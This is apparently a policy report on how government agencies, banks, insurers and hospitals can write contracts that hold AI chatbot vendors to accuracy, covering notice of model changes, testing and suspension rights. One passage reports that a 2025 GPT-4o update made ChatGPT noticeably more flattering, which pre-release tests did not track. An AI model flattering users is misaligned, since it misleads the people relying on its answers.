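Answers can also get worse while the model stays the same. In August 2025 Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and customers got poorer answers even though they had specified the right model. The fault affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.

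A chatbot's error rate can rise without any change by the vendor if residents start asking different questions. Suppose the chatbot errs on 20% of questions about overpayments and 3% of all others. If overpayments make up 10% of questions, the overall error rate is 4.7%. If the state then mails thousands of overpayment letters and the share rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 8.1%. A duty to give notice of changes wouldn't apply because the vendor changed nothing, so the agency would find out only by regularly grading real conversations.

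### What the notice duties miss

| Source of the duty | What triggers notice | When notice is due |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's final clause | The contractor identifies a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness, increases bias or weakens safeguards | Within seven calendar days |
| Energy Department clause | Material changes to architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation that are reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety | In advance, with no set number of days |
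| Anthropic's retirement policy | Anthropic plans to retire a publicly released model | At least 60 days in advance |

GSA's seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies the change, as Zava points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), so the notice is not an advance warning. In the Anthropic case, users began complaining in early August, but the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Under a clause like GSA's, the seven days would have started in late August at the earliest.

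A vendor that never tests its chatbot on SNAP questions may never identify a decline, in which case it owes no notice. OpenAI missed a problem in a similar way in April 2025, when an update to its model GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. Its tests before release had generally looked good, but none tracked flattery, and it began withdrawing the update three days after release. The agency can also require the vendor to measure the error rate on each listed topic every month, so that failing to measure it would breach the contract.

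The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that prime contractors often don't know a model has changed unless the developer publishes release notes. It asked GSA to limit the duty to changes the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover from what the developer disclosed. This is a weak objection to the seven-day notice, because a contractor doesn't owe that notice until it has identified the change. The Coalition's wording might benefit the agency, because a contractor that ignored published release notes would find it harder to claim it didn't know about a change.

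The Coalition had a better case against another duty in the June draft. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) describes a requirement for at least 30 days' written notice before material changes, such as switching to another provider. An integrator can promise that for its own changes but not for the developer's. The agency could require 30 days' notice of changes the integrator controls and require it to promptly forward any notice from the developer. According to Zava, GSA's final clause gives the contractor five business days to tell the government after hearing that another company is retiring the model.

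The parties may also disagree about which changes are "material". If the word refers to size, one edited sentence in the system prompt might not count even if it doubled the error rate. GSA's June draft avoided this by covering "any modification that could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. The Association for Competitive Technology replied that any software change could do that, and that vendors may update a system's components many times a day. A contract could instead define a material change by its measured effect, such as a rise of two percentage points in the error rate on any listed topic, and also list changes that always count, such as a new model.

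The Energy Department's trigger is wider than GSA's in one respect, because it covers changes likely to affect factuality for better or worse. A vendor switching from o1 to o3 would have had to give notice even if it considered o3 an improvement. But the department's list does not mention system prompts or the documents that a chatbot consults, and vendors cannot give advance notice of accidental changes. The department also sets no minimum notice period, so a vendor could comply by giving notice the evening before a change. The department told its officers to put update notification procedures in their solicitations, so they can set a minimum there.

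Retirement policies give more time but cover only whether a model remains available. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Customers had 61 days' notice, but an agency couldn't learn from it whether the new model's answers about Missouri's rule on expiring benefits would be correct.

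### What the agency can check for itself

The agency can require the integrator to use a fixed version of the model, which the developer identifies by date and does not update. It can also forbid changes to the system prompt without its approval. It shouldn't freeze the policy manual, because income limits change every October. A fixed version is available only until the developer retires it. The Sonnet version that Anthropic retired has the date 29 September 2025 in its name, so customers could use it for about 14 months. A three-year contract would probably outlast two such versions.

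Before a switch, the agency needs access to the new version while the old one is still running, so it can test both on the same questions. GSA's final clause requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to provide at least 30 calendar days of this access for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava warns that the clause doesn't guarantee this access, and that the time is of little use to a buyer that has no test cases of its own.

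Between switches, the agency could ask the chatbot 100 standard questions every week and have software compare the replies with the correct figures. This would quickly reveal an outdated income limit, but not a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5%, which would add only about two errors to each week's results. Once someone has noticed a problem, logs can help explain it. The Energy Department requires features that let the government record and audit interactions. If each record includes the model version, the system prompt and the manual passages the chatbot retrieved, the agency can see what changed just before the errors began.

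The same clause requires a way for users to report false outputs, and periodic summaries of the reports if the government asks. But residents are bad at spotting wrong answers because they ask the chatbot about rules they don't know. Someone who loses an old balance may discover the mistake months later, or never connect it with the chatbot. Caseworkers and call-centre staff would notice more errors, so the agency should let them report errors too.

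The department also requires the contractor to re-verify every year that the system still complies. A contractor could re-verify in January, switch models in February, and not have to verify the new model until the following January. The clause lets the government specify a different schedule, so an officer could also require re-verification after every new version. The contractor provides its summary report only on request, so an agency that forgot to ask could miss a bad result.

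The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) announced five AI clauses in its Acquisition Instruction 26-02, for all but the smallest federal purchases. Clause AS-2605 directs contractors to support regular monitoring and evaluation throughout the system's life, to ensure its continued performance, accuracy, effectiveness and trustworthiness. This covers declines that occur without a change to the model, such as the one after the overpayment letters. "Regular" could mean weekly or yearly, so a HUD officer would still need to agree with the contractor on a schedule, a set of questions and an error rate that requires action. Another clause, AS-2604, protects HUD against dependence on one vendor, which would help if a test showed that HUD needed to leave that vendor.

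### The benefits chatbot goes through an update

Suppose the agency's contract includes GSA's terms on successor access and forwarded notices, along with the earlier requirement of an error rate below 5% on a test. The developer then retires the model.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The developer tells the integrator that the model will retire on 2 August | Nothing, because it doesn't know yet |
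| 8 June | The integrator forwards the notice, five business days later | To test the successor before agreeing to it |
| 15 June | The integrator connects the successor to the manual and opens it to the agency | To put 1,000 new questions to both versions |
| 6 July | Staff finish grading. The old version answered 900 questions and got 27 wrong; the successor answered 960 and got 48 wrong | To reject the successor as configured |
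| 9 July | The integrator instructs the successor to decline when the manual has no relevant passage | To repeat the test with fresh questions |
| 20 July | The successor answers 890 questions and gets 25 wrong | To approve a trial |
| 22 July | A tenth of residents start using the successor, and staff grade a sample of its answers | To keep everyone else on the old version |
| 29 July | The sample shows no new kinds of error | To switch everyone, four days before the old version retires |

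The successor gave 912 right answers, compared with 873 from the old version, but at 10,000 questions a month it would also have given 480 wrong answers instead of 270. On 6 July the integrator could still truthfully have called it more accurate. An integrator that measured only right answers would have seen nothing to report under the seven-day rule.

Grading took up most of the time. At three minutes an answer, two graders who each grade all 2,000 answers need two and a half weeks of full-time work. They could finish within the 30 days' notice for a major version but not within the 15 days for a minor one. Since version numbers are a poor guide to how differently a model will answer SNAP questions, the agency should ask for 30 days' notice in both cases or keep a shorter test ready.

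If the successor had failed again on 20 July, the agency would have had 13 days left. It could have restricted the chatbot to topics on which the successor did well, asked for another developer's model, or sent residents to the call centre from 2 August. The contract should specify who pays for each option. Otherwise the integrator could tell the agency at the end of July that it must choose between the failed successor and no chatbot.

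### The government's own tests and its right to suspend

Will reports that under GSA's final clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM". According to Zava, the government may test the system as configured for its users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. Testing the developer's model alone would miss errors caused by the integrator's filter or an outdated manual.

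The government may also suspend use of the model "at any time". If the chatbot quoted last year's income limits on the morning of 1 October, an agency with this right could switch it off that morning without first proving a breach. The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so an agency that had to wait for the report could leave residents with wrong answers for three days. But an agency could also suspend a chatbot that works well. A fair term for the benefits agency would let it suspend use immediately, require it to give written reasons within a few days, and stop the fee only if the chatbot then failed a test.

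Vendors object mainly to secret test methods. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that firms would raise prices to cover the risk of failing a test they couldn't prepare for, and that small firms might not bid. It also noted that the June draft set no minimum time between a notice of failure and termination.

PilieroMazza noted that the same draft required the government to disclose enough information for the contractor to fix an alleged performance problem. That may not be enough to contest the test result. For example, a vendor might learn that its chatbot misstates the overpayment rules, but not how many questions the government asked or how it graded the answers.

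The government has to keep its test questions secret, but not the topics, the grading rules or the pass mark. The benefits agency could put all three in the contract. After a failed test, the agency could give the vendor the questions that the chatbot got wrong, with the grades, and replace those questions with new ones from its call records.

The dispute over what the government may test for is harder to settle. The clause's list of subjects includes "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that testing for bias was hard to criticise, but that people could understand "ideological content" very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left less room for political misuse than earlier drafts, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

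The right to suspend makes this worry more serious, because an official who disliked a chatbot's answers could switch it off without showing that any were false. The benefits agency has little need for such broad discretion. It could allow suspension only for inaccurate answers, security problems or harm to residents. It could then still act on 1 October, and vendors would have less reason to charge for political risk.

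## Contracts of banks, insurers and health providers

The benefits agency decides for itself how much evidence of reliability to demand from its vendor, but a bank that buys a chatbot also has a supervisor who may ask to see the evidence.

### How a rule for the buyer reaches the seller

In the United States, a bank customer who waits more than 60 days after receiving a statement to report an unauthorised debit may have to bear later losses. If a bank's chatbot tells customers they have 90 days, the bank is responsible, even if another company built the model. Under *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (Federal Register, 2023), which three federal banking agencies issued jointly, a bank that uses a third party is still responsible for complying with the law.

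The bank therefore needs to know before launch how often the chatbot gets such questions wrong. It asks the vendor for test results and includes a contract term requiring the vendor to keep supplying them. A rule that applies only to banks thus creates a duty for a software company that may never have dealt with a banking supervisor.

A vendor that refuses to give one bank its results loses only that customer, but it could lose the whole sector if every bank has to ask for the same results. This pressure works only if supervisors would object to a bank that bought without the results, and if the bank could buy from another vendor. Both conditions look doubtful in American banking at the end of 2026.

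### What supervisors ask about vendor models

For 15 years the main reference for banks was SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter on model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. Under SR 11-7, banks were to require vendors to explain a model's design, supply test results showing it worked, and state its limitations. They were also to expect vendors to keep monitoring the model and disclose what they found. If a vendor kept its code secret, the bank could rely more on its own tests, for example by varying the inputs to see how the output changed.

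SR 11-7 also recommended that banks consider a range of outputs instead of a single figure. If a model predicts that 4% of a $1 billion loan portfolio will default, but anything from 3% to 6% is plausible, a bank that sees only the 4% will prepare for $40 million of defaults when it might face $60 million.

In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), known as SR 26-2. It still says validation should assess a model's reliability and limitations, generally before first use. A bank that must use a model before validating it should tell the people concerned about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The passage on vendors is weaker than the one in SR 11-7. It no longer tells banks to require test results from the vendor, and it omits the earlier advice on ranges. It accepts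 that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, and calls it sound practice to develop an understanding of the model's design, development data and performance.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving" in a footnote. It therefore covers a credit score a bank buys from a vendor but not a chatbot built on a language model. The agencies still expect a bank's ordinary governance to determine the controls on the excluded tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the footnote the same way and notes that the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of generative AI.

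In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap by giving its examiners a framework for evaluating "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI (OCC, 2026). The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A chatbot that explains the 60-day deadline might therefore need closer checks than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos.

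According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring under the OCC's framework may address rare events that could do material harm, as well as average performance. Such monitoring would be useful for a chatbot that is right 98% of the time but often misstates one important deadline. However, the framework sets no expectations for banks, so a bank can't tell a vendor that the OCC requires a particular test.

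State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published AI questions for examiners in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The group's playbook also lists documents that examiners may use. A bank could show a vendor that list as evidence of what the bank may have to produce.

### The contract topics that supervisors may drop

The 2023 guidance on third parties has no exclusion for generative AI. It describes 17 topics that banks typically consider when they negotiate a contract, and several of them could help with wrong answers:

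- Performance measures should not reward volume or speed "without regard for accuracy". A bank that paid its vendor for each conversation the chatbot completed without human help would be ignoring this advice.
- The contract often gives the bank a right to audit the vendor and provides for remediation when the audit finds a problem.
- The bank should assess whether any limit on liability is in proportion to its possible loss.
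- If a subcontractor does an integral part of the work, the contract may require reports on whether the subcontractor meets the performance measures. For a chatbot, the subcontractor could be the model's developer.

The guidance is not binding and sets no error rate. It is useful to a bank because a purchasing officer can cite its page on audits when a vendor asks why the bank wants audits.

The agencies proposed a replacement on 11 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the new text omits the lists of factors for contract negotiation and monitoring, which the agencies consider too detailed. Banks would remain liable for what their vendors do in regulated activities. The agencies will accept comments until 16 December, according to *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party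 Risk Management Guidance* (Newsroom America, 2026). They will withdraw the 2023 guidance once they finish the replacement.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover a language model? | What a bank can show a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 | Replaced in April 2026 | Not in force | Nothing current |
| SR 26-2 | In force, not binding | No | Sound practice for other types of model |
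| 2023 third-party guidance | In force, not binding | Yes, as a service from a third party | 17 contract topics |
| Proposed third-party guidance | Open for comment | Yes, as a service from a third party | General principles, with no list of contract topics |
| OCC examiner framework | In use, not binding | Yes | Matters that an examiner may consider |

### A bank that can't get validation data

Suppose a bank has chosen a model for its chatbot. The developer supplies a public model card with scores on general tests, but refuses to describe its training data or provide results on banking questions. It may not have any such results.

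Under the 2023 guidance, the bank should record what information it couldn't obtain, work out what risk that leaves, and consider ways to reduce it. The bank might obtain other information, add controls or monitoring, or use a different vendor.

The most useful information would come from the bank's own test. Suppose the bank puts 1,000 customer questions to the chatbot, and its compliance staff find 30 wrong answers. Twelve of them are among the 200 questions about disputed transactions, an error rate of 6%, compared with just over 2% for the other 800. The bank could hardly have learned this from the developer's training data. But the test doesn't show why the chatbot fails on disputes or how the next version will do, so the bank has to repeat it after every significant change.

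The bank could also narrow the chatbot's use. With 20,000 questions a month in the same proportions, the chatbot would give 600 wrong answers, 240 of them about disputes. Sending all 4,000 dispute questions to staff would take 400 hours a month at six minutes each, and the chatbot would still give 360 wrong answers on other topics. A cheaper solution is to display text written by the bank's lawyers whenever someone asks about a dispute. The bank could instead have employees check the chatbot's drafts, but the caseworkers in the SNAP experiment often followed wrong suggestions, so the bank would need to test this separately.

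Changing supplier may help less than it seems, because a rival could offer more validation documents but a less accurate model, such as one that gets 5% of the bank's questions wrong. An open-weight model, which the bank can run on its own computers, may not come with its training data either, but the bank could keep the model unchanged and test it as often as it liked.

Smaller banks could pool their efforts. The 60-day rule is federal, so 40 banks could pay for one set of test questions about it, whereas SNAP agencies in different states need different questions. The 2023 guidance permits this joint work as long as each bank considers whether the results fit its own use. According to the guidance, banks may also get better terms by negotiating as a group. The proposed replacement also mentions consortia.

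A supervisor would probably accept a bank's use of a chatbot if the bank had recorded which data were missing, tested the answers and restricted the topic the chatbot handled poorly. The proposal would make this easier, because examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and a bank could decide that other factors made up for information a vendor couldn't share. A bank that had only the developer's refusal on file would be in a weaker position, because it wouldn't know how often its chatbot misinformed customers.

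Even then, an examiner might find it hard to press the bank. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) raised the standard for issuing "Matters Requiring Attention", the formal findings examiners use to tell a bank to fix a problem, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). When the agencies proposed the change, the FDIC's acting chairman wanted examiners to put material risks ahead of process-related items. An examiner could see a missing validation file as a process-related item, but would find it harder to dismiss 240 wrong answers a month about customers' legal rights.

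### How often banks get what they ask for

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many banks obtain test results, audit rights or accuracy terms from AI vendors. The most detailed account is *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), which the Consumer Bankers Association and three other trade groups produced after a discussion with banks, vendors, and current and former officials. Participants included JPMorgan Chase, Capital One and Anthropic.

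The report finds that banks "frequently lack sufficient bargaining power" to get information, audit rights or contractual protections from large vendors, especially in cloud computing and AI. A bank may be unable to obtain testing results or performance data, and it can't credibly threaten to leave when only a few firms sell the most capable models. Many small vendors don't know what supervisors expect of banks and are unprepared for banks' questions. They may cooperate once a bank shows them the guidance.

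Participants said that the guidance's detail helps banks push back when vendors, including AI companies, resist reasonable requests. They feared losing that help if the agencies made the text more general, as the September proposal would. One participant also said that the exclusion of generative AI from the model risk guidance could damage banks' oversight of vendors.

The trade groups also want examiners not to criticise banks for failing to get information that is "not commercially obtainable". This is fair to a small bank, but it conflicts with the first request. If a developer knows that the bank can buy the model without the data, the bank can no longer say that its supervisor forbids this. The developer can also largely decide what is commercially obtainable, because it can refuse to give the information to anyone.

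The agencies could avoid this conflict by questioning vendors directly. The Bank Service Company Act lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and the trade groups encourage them to look at model risk in those examinations. Supervisors have also complained about an older technology, saying that the companies running banks' central account systems sometimes give banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). One examination of a developer could replace hundreds of separate requests, although the agencies would need a way to share the findings with banks.

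The trade groups represent banks that would like examiners to be more lenient, so they have a reason to emphasise how little banks can obtain. Barry's article on AI vendors' terms suggested instead that large financial institutions have the power to demand accuracy warranties but mostly don't use it. Both could be true, because a large bank may have a lot of power over an integrator that wants its business but very little over the developer behind it.

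British evidence suggests that the lack of information is widespread. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they fully understood it. The regulators attributed this largely to the use of third-party models. The survey doesn't show whether the firms had asked their vendors for more information.

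### Which European contract terms could reach a wrong answer

EU law puts a bank in a stronger position when a vendor refuses contract terms, because the law prescribes them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 30 lists what their contracts for digital services must contain. A hosted language model probably counts as such a service, since the definition covers digital and data services that a provider supplies on an ongoing basis.

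Some of the terms are mandatory only if the service supports a "critical or important" function. The test includes whether defective performance of the function would materially impair the firm's compliance with its legal obligations. Handling disputed payments through a chatbot might qualify, but using one to give branch opening hours would not.

| Term under Article 30 | When it is mandatory | Main concern | Could it reach a wrong answer? |
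|---|---|---|---|
| Description of service levels | Always | What the vendor must deliver | Yes, if the levels include accuracy |
| Protection, recovery and return of data | Always | Security and loss of data | No, because it protects stored data rather than the truth of answers |
| Help with incidents | Always | Outages and attacks | Rarely, because an incident must compromise the security of a system |
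| Precise performance targets, with correction when the vendor misses them | Critical or important functions | Any quality that the parties measure | Yes, if one target is an error rate |
| Notice of developments that could affect the service levels | Critical or important functions | Continuity | Yes, if an error rate is one of the levels |
| Contingency plans and security tests | Critical or important functions | Availability and security | No |
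| Monitoring, inspection and audit | Critical or important functions | Oversight of the vendor | Yes, if the bank uses it to examine accuracy tests |
| Exit plan with a transition period | Critical or important functions | Availability | Indirectly, because the bank can leave a poor model without losing the service |

A contract's effect on reliability depends almost entirely on its performance targets. A vendor that promises 99.9% availability may be offline for about 43 minutes a month, and it could meet that target while its chatbot gave 600 wrong answers. If the bank also requires an error rate of at most 3% on a defined test, several other terms become useful. These terms require the vendor to give notice of any change that might push the rate above 3%, let the bank inspect the vendor's test records, and provide for correction if the vendor misses the target.

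DORA doesn't require the bank to add an error rate, though. A bank could satisfy Article 30 with targets for uptime and response speed alone. Annex G of the EU model clauses has the same gap. Once it applies, the AI Act's duty to declare accuracy will help with credit scoring, but probably not with most customer service chatbots.

Some participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's discussion thought DORA was too prescriptive, particularly about subcontractors. A small bank may struggle to get a global developer to accept inspections. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the developer's other clients, so the developer might offer an independent auditor's report instead. The bank should check that the auditor looked at accuracy, because these reports often cover only security.

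### Insurers and the commissioners' bulletin

State commissioners regulate American insurers. The commissioners' national association adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version of it by 2025. The bulletin explains how commissioners expect insurers to follow existing law when they use AI, including AI they buy.

An insurer should assess the vendor and its system to make sure that decisions made with the system's help meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. "Where appropriate and available", its contracts should let it audit the vendor or receive audit reports, and should require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. Neither term sets a level of accuracy, and an insurer can leave out a term its vendor refuses, because the terms are expected only where "available".

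The bulletin's list of records that a commissioner may request could have more effect. It includes the insurer's checks on the vendor, the vendor contracts and any warranties in them, and documents on validation, testing and model drift. An insurer that might have to produce these records has a reason to collect them before it signs a contract.

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to answer questions about home insurance. The model tells a customer with a burst pipe that the policy excludes water damage, although the exclusion covers only floods. Many states forbid insurers from knowingly misrepresenting what a policy covers. If the vendor's tests show that the model makes this mistake in 8% of water claims, an insurer that has seen the results would struggle to claim it didn't know, so it might prefer not to ask for them. An insurance commissioner who routinely requests validation records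 removes that incentive, because an insurer with no records would have to explain why.

### Hospitals are losing a disclosure rule

Hospitals have been able to get some of this information without bargaining for it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies patient-record software. The certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) set new certification criteria for "decision support interventions", tools that help clinicians make decisions.

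According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 "source attributes" covering the tool's developer, funding, intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance. The rule set no minimum accuracy, and software developers could mark some attributes, such as validation on outside data, as unavailable.

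In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis alert that hundreds of hospitals used. It missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and was much worse at telling them apart from other patients than its developer had reported. A hospital that knew no one outside the developer had validated the alert could have run the same test before relying on it.

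ONC proposed in December 2025 to remove these disclosures, which it calls a "model card". It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the 34 ONC had proposed, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But it still eliminated the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

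Most of the changes in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) take effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, and a few follow on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the disclosure rule will therefore remain in force for only a few more weeks.

ONC's argument is plausible for clinicians, because a nurse who gets a sepsis alert won't stop to read 31 facts about it. But the hospital committee that decides whether to buy the tool has time to read them, and it needs to know whether anyone has validated the alert on patients like the hospital's.

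The old rule applied to the seller, so a rural clinic received the same disclosures as a large hospital group. Once the rule ends, each buyer will have to ask for them, and the clinic will have less bargaining power. It can still copy the list of attributes into its contract. Vendors have had to prepare this information since January 2025, so they could hardly refuse to keep supplying it because of the cost of starting from scratch. The clinic should also require an update whenever the tool changes, because the disclosures from 2025 may describe a version it no longer uses.

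## Whether buyers' clauses change what vendors build

A vendor could sign every clause described so far and go on selling the same chatbot. The case for using purchases to make language models more reliable rests on five premises:

1. The buyer's custom matters to the vendor.
2. Somebody can check whether the vendor has met the requirement.
3. The buyer has the skill to do the checking.
4. A vendor that falls short loses something.
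5. The vendor responds by improving the chatbot and not only its paperwork.

All five conditions have to hold. If each held in 80% of purchases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about a third. But the conditions are probably linked, since an agency that can test a chatbot is also more likely to penalise a bad one, so the share would be higher.

### What government custom is worth to a developer

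In 2025 GSA began OneGov, a programme for negotiating prices for the whole federal government. AI developers offered their models almost free. The table compares those first prices with the prices GSA's *Buy SI* listed on 25 November 2026.

| Developer | First price | Price in late November 2026 | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off the cost of use | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off the cost of use | January 2029 |
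| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

A buyer usually pressures a vendor by withholding money, but that doesn't work when prices are this low. On a $0.47 order, GSA's 25% cap on a vendor's removal costs would be 12 cents.

The developers presumably wanted users more than revenue. Once an agency's staff have built their work around one model, switching takes time and retraining, so the developer can charge more. Federal purchasing rules warn against a similar practice, "buying-in", in which a firm bids below its expected cost and plans to recover the loss on later orders. Cheap trials also weaken the agency's position on reliability, because it can most easily insist on a limit on errors before its staff depend on the product. In the summer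 of 2026, the month before the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deals were due to expire, FedScoop found no public plan for what would follow them.

Two of the deals now give vendors meaningful revenue to lose. GSA announced that OpenAI would charge by use, with no minimum order, and Anthropic agreed to similar terms in October. Agencies can therefore withhold that revenue by moving their work to another model, without breaking a commitment.

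Government purchases are still modest for a developer of Anthropic's size. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the expected saving to government at $1 billion. A 40% discount saves that much on purchases with a list price of $2.5 billion, so governments would pay $1.5 billion over about 27 months, or roughly $670 million a year. That would have been just under 5% of the $14 billion in annual revenue, extrapolated from recent sales, that Anthropic reported in February 2026, and the company has grown a great deal since. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

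The government can also influence vendors by means other than spending. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists government actions and attitudes as a risk to its revenue and reputation. A developer may therefore care far more about federal approval than about federal purchases.

The benefits agency has more influence over an integrator. The Federation of American Scientists puts the median state AI contract at about $1 million, based on a 2023 dataset of more than 600 contracts. An integrator with four customers of that size gets a quarter of its revenue from the agency. This gives the agency some power over how the chatbot searches the manual and when it declines to answer, but hardly any over the underlying model.

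### How sellers softened the federal clause

The history of GSA's clause is also evidence about bargaining power. GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing contracts in spring 2026. After publishing the March draft, it postponed the clause to a later update and gave firms until 3 April to comment, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Crowell & Moring noted that in June GSA let contractors keep trade secrets out of the documents they hand over. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reported that contractors wanted more changes.

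In August Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause. It argued that GSA had no authority to make such a rule for the whole government and that the duties were incompatible with how companies normally sell AI. Will reports that other firms warned they might have to sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. The October version required only "reasonable efforts" on accuracy.

GSA may have had bargaining power despite these concessions. No developer could have kept an absolute promise of truthful answers, so GSA lost little by dropping it. PilieroMazza considers the duties that survived the June revision more detailed and easier to enforce than the March ones. Developers also kept selling to the government. OpenAI's new deal incorporates GSA's AI terms, and Anthropic announced its own deal eight days after the final clause took effect.

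GSA chose to relax the duty on accuracy while widening its own right to suspend a model at any time. A buyer that cared most about wrong answers would probably have given up some of the right to suspend in order to keep the accuracy duty, or at least have asked for an error rate in return for relaxing it.

### The Anthropic dispute

The federal government has used its full purchasing power against one AI developer, Anthropic, in a dispute over how the military could use its model, Claude. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. In March 2026, after months of negotiation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic says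 the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it.

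Both sides appealed to reliability. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the appeals court's majority worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. A vendor that tells its customer where a product is unsafe is making the kind of disclosure the clauses call for, although Anthropic went further and forbade the use. Other vendors may have concluded that telling the government about a serious limit is risky, which would make those clauses less effective.

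The dispute also affected GSA's March draft. According to Burr & Forman, the draft barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". A rule that the chatbot should decline to answer when it finds no passage in the manual could count as such a policy. The draft also required models to acknowledge uncertainty. A chatbot could comply with both provisions by guessing and adding a warning, but that is worse for a resident than declining to answer and giving a phone number.

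Withholding a month's fee could still persuade a developer to lower its error rate, even though Anthropic kept its restrictions at a cost it puts in the billions. Anthropic was defending a principle. No developer is attached to its error rate in that way, and most would like to lower it for their other customers anyway.

Government buyers also act independently of one another. In June, while the federal designation stood, California gave all its agencies access to Claude at half price (Constantin, 2026). A developer that loses one public customer over a clause may find another that doesn't ask for it.

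### Why a measured quality can crowd out an unmeasured one

Even a powerful buyer can't put everything it wants into a contract. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, examines how this limit affects when a government should hire a contractor, with prisons as its main example. In their model, the contract covers a basic service at a fixed price but leaves out some aspects of quality because nobody could prove in court whether the contractor had delivered them.

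The contractor can put effort into cutting costs, but this effort also damages quality that the contract doesn't specify. Suppose effort *e* saves *c*(*e*) and does damage *b*(*e*). The best level of effort for the public maximises *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) − *e*. The contractor keeps the saving and doesn't suffer the damage, so it maximises *c*(*e*) − *e* and cuts too much.

The contractor can also look for ways to raise quality, but the contract doesn't mention them, so the contractor has to negotiate payment afterwards. If effort *i* adds value β(*i*) and the two sides split the gain equally, the contractor maximises ½β(*i*) − *i*. The public would want it to maximise β(*i*) − *i*, so the contractor improves quality too little.

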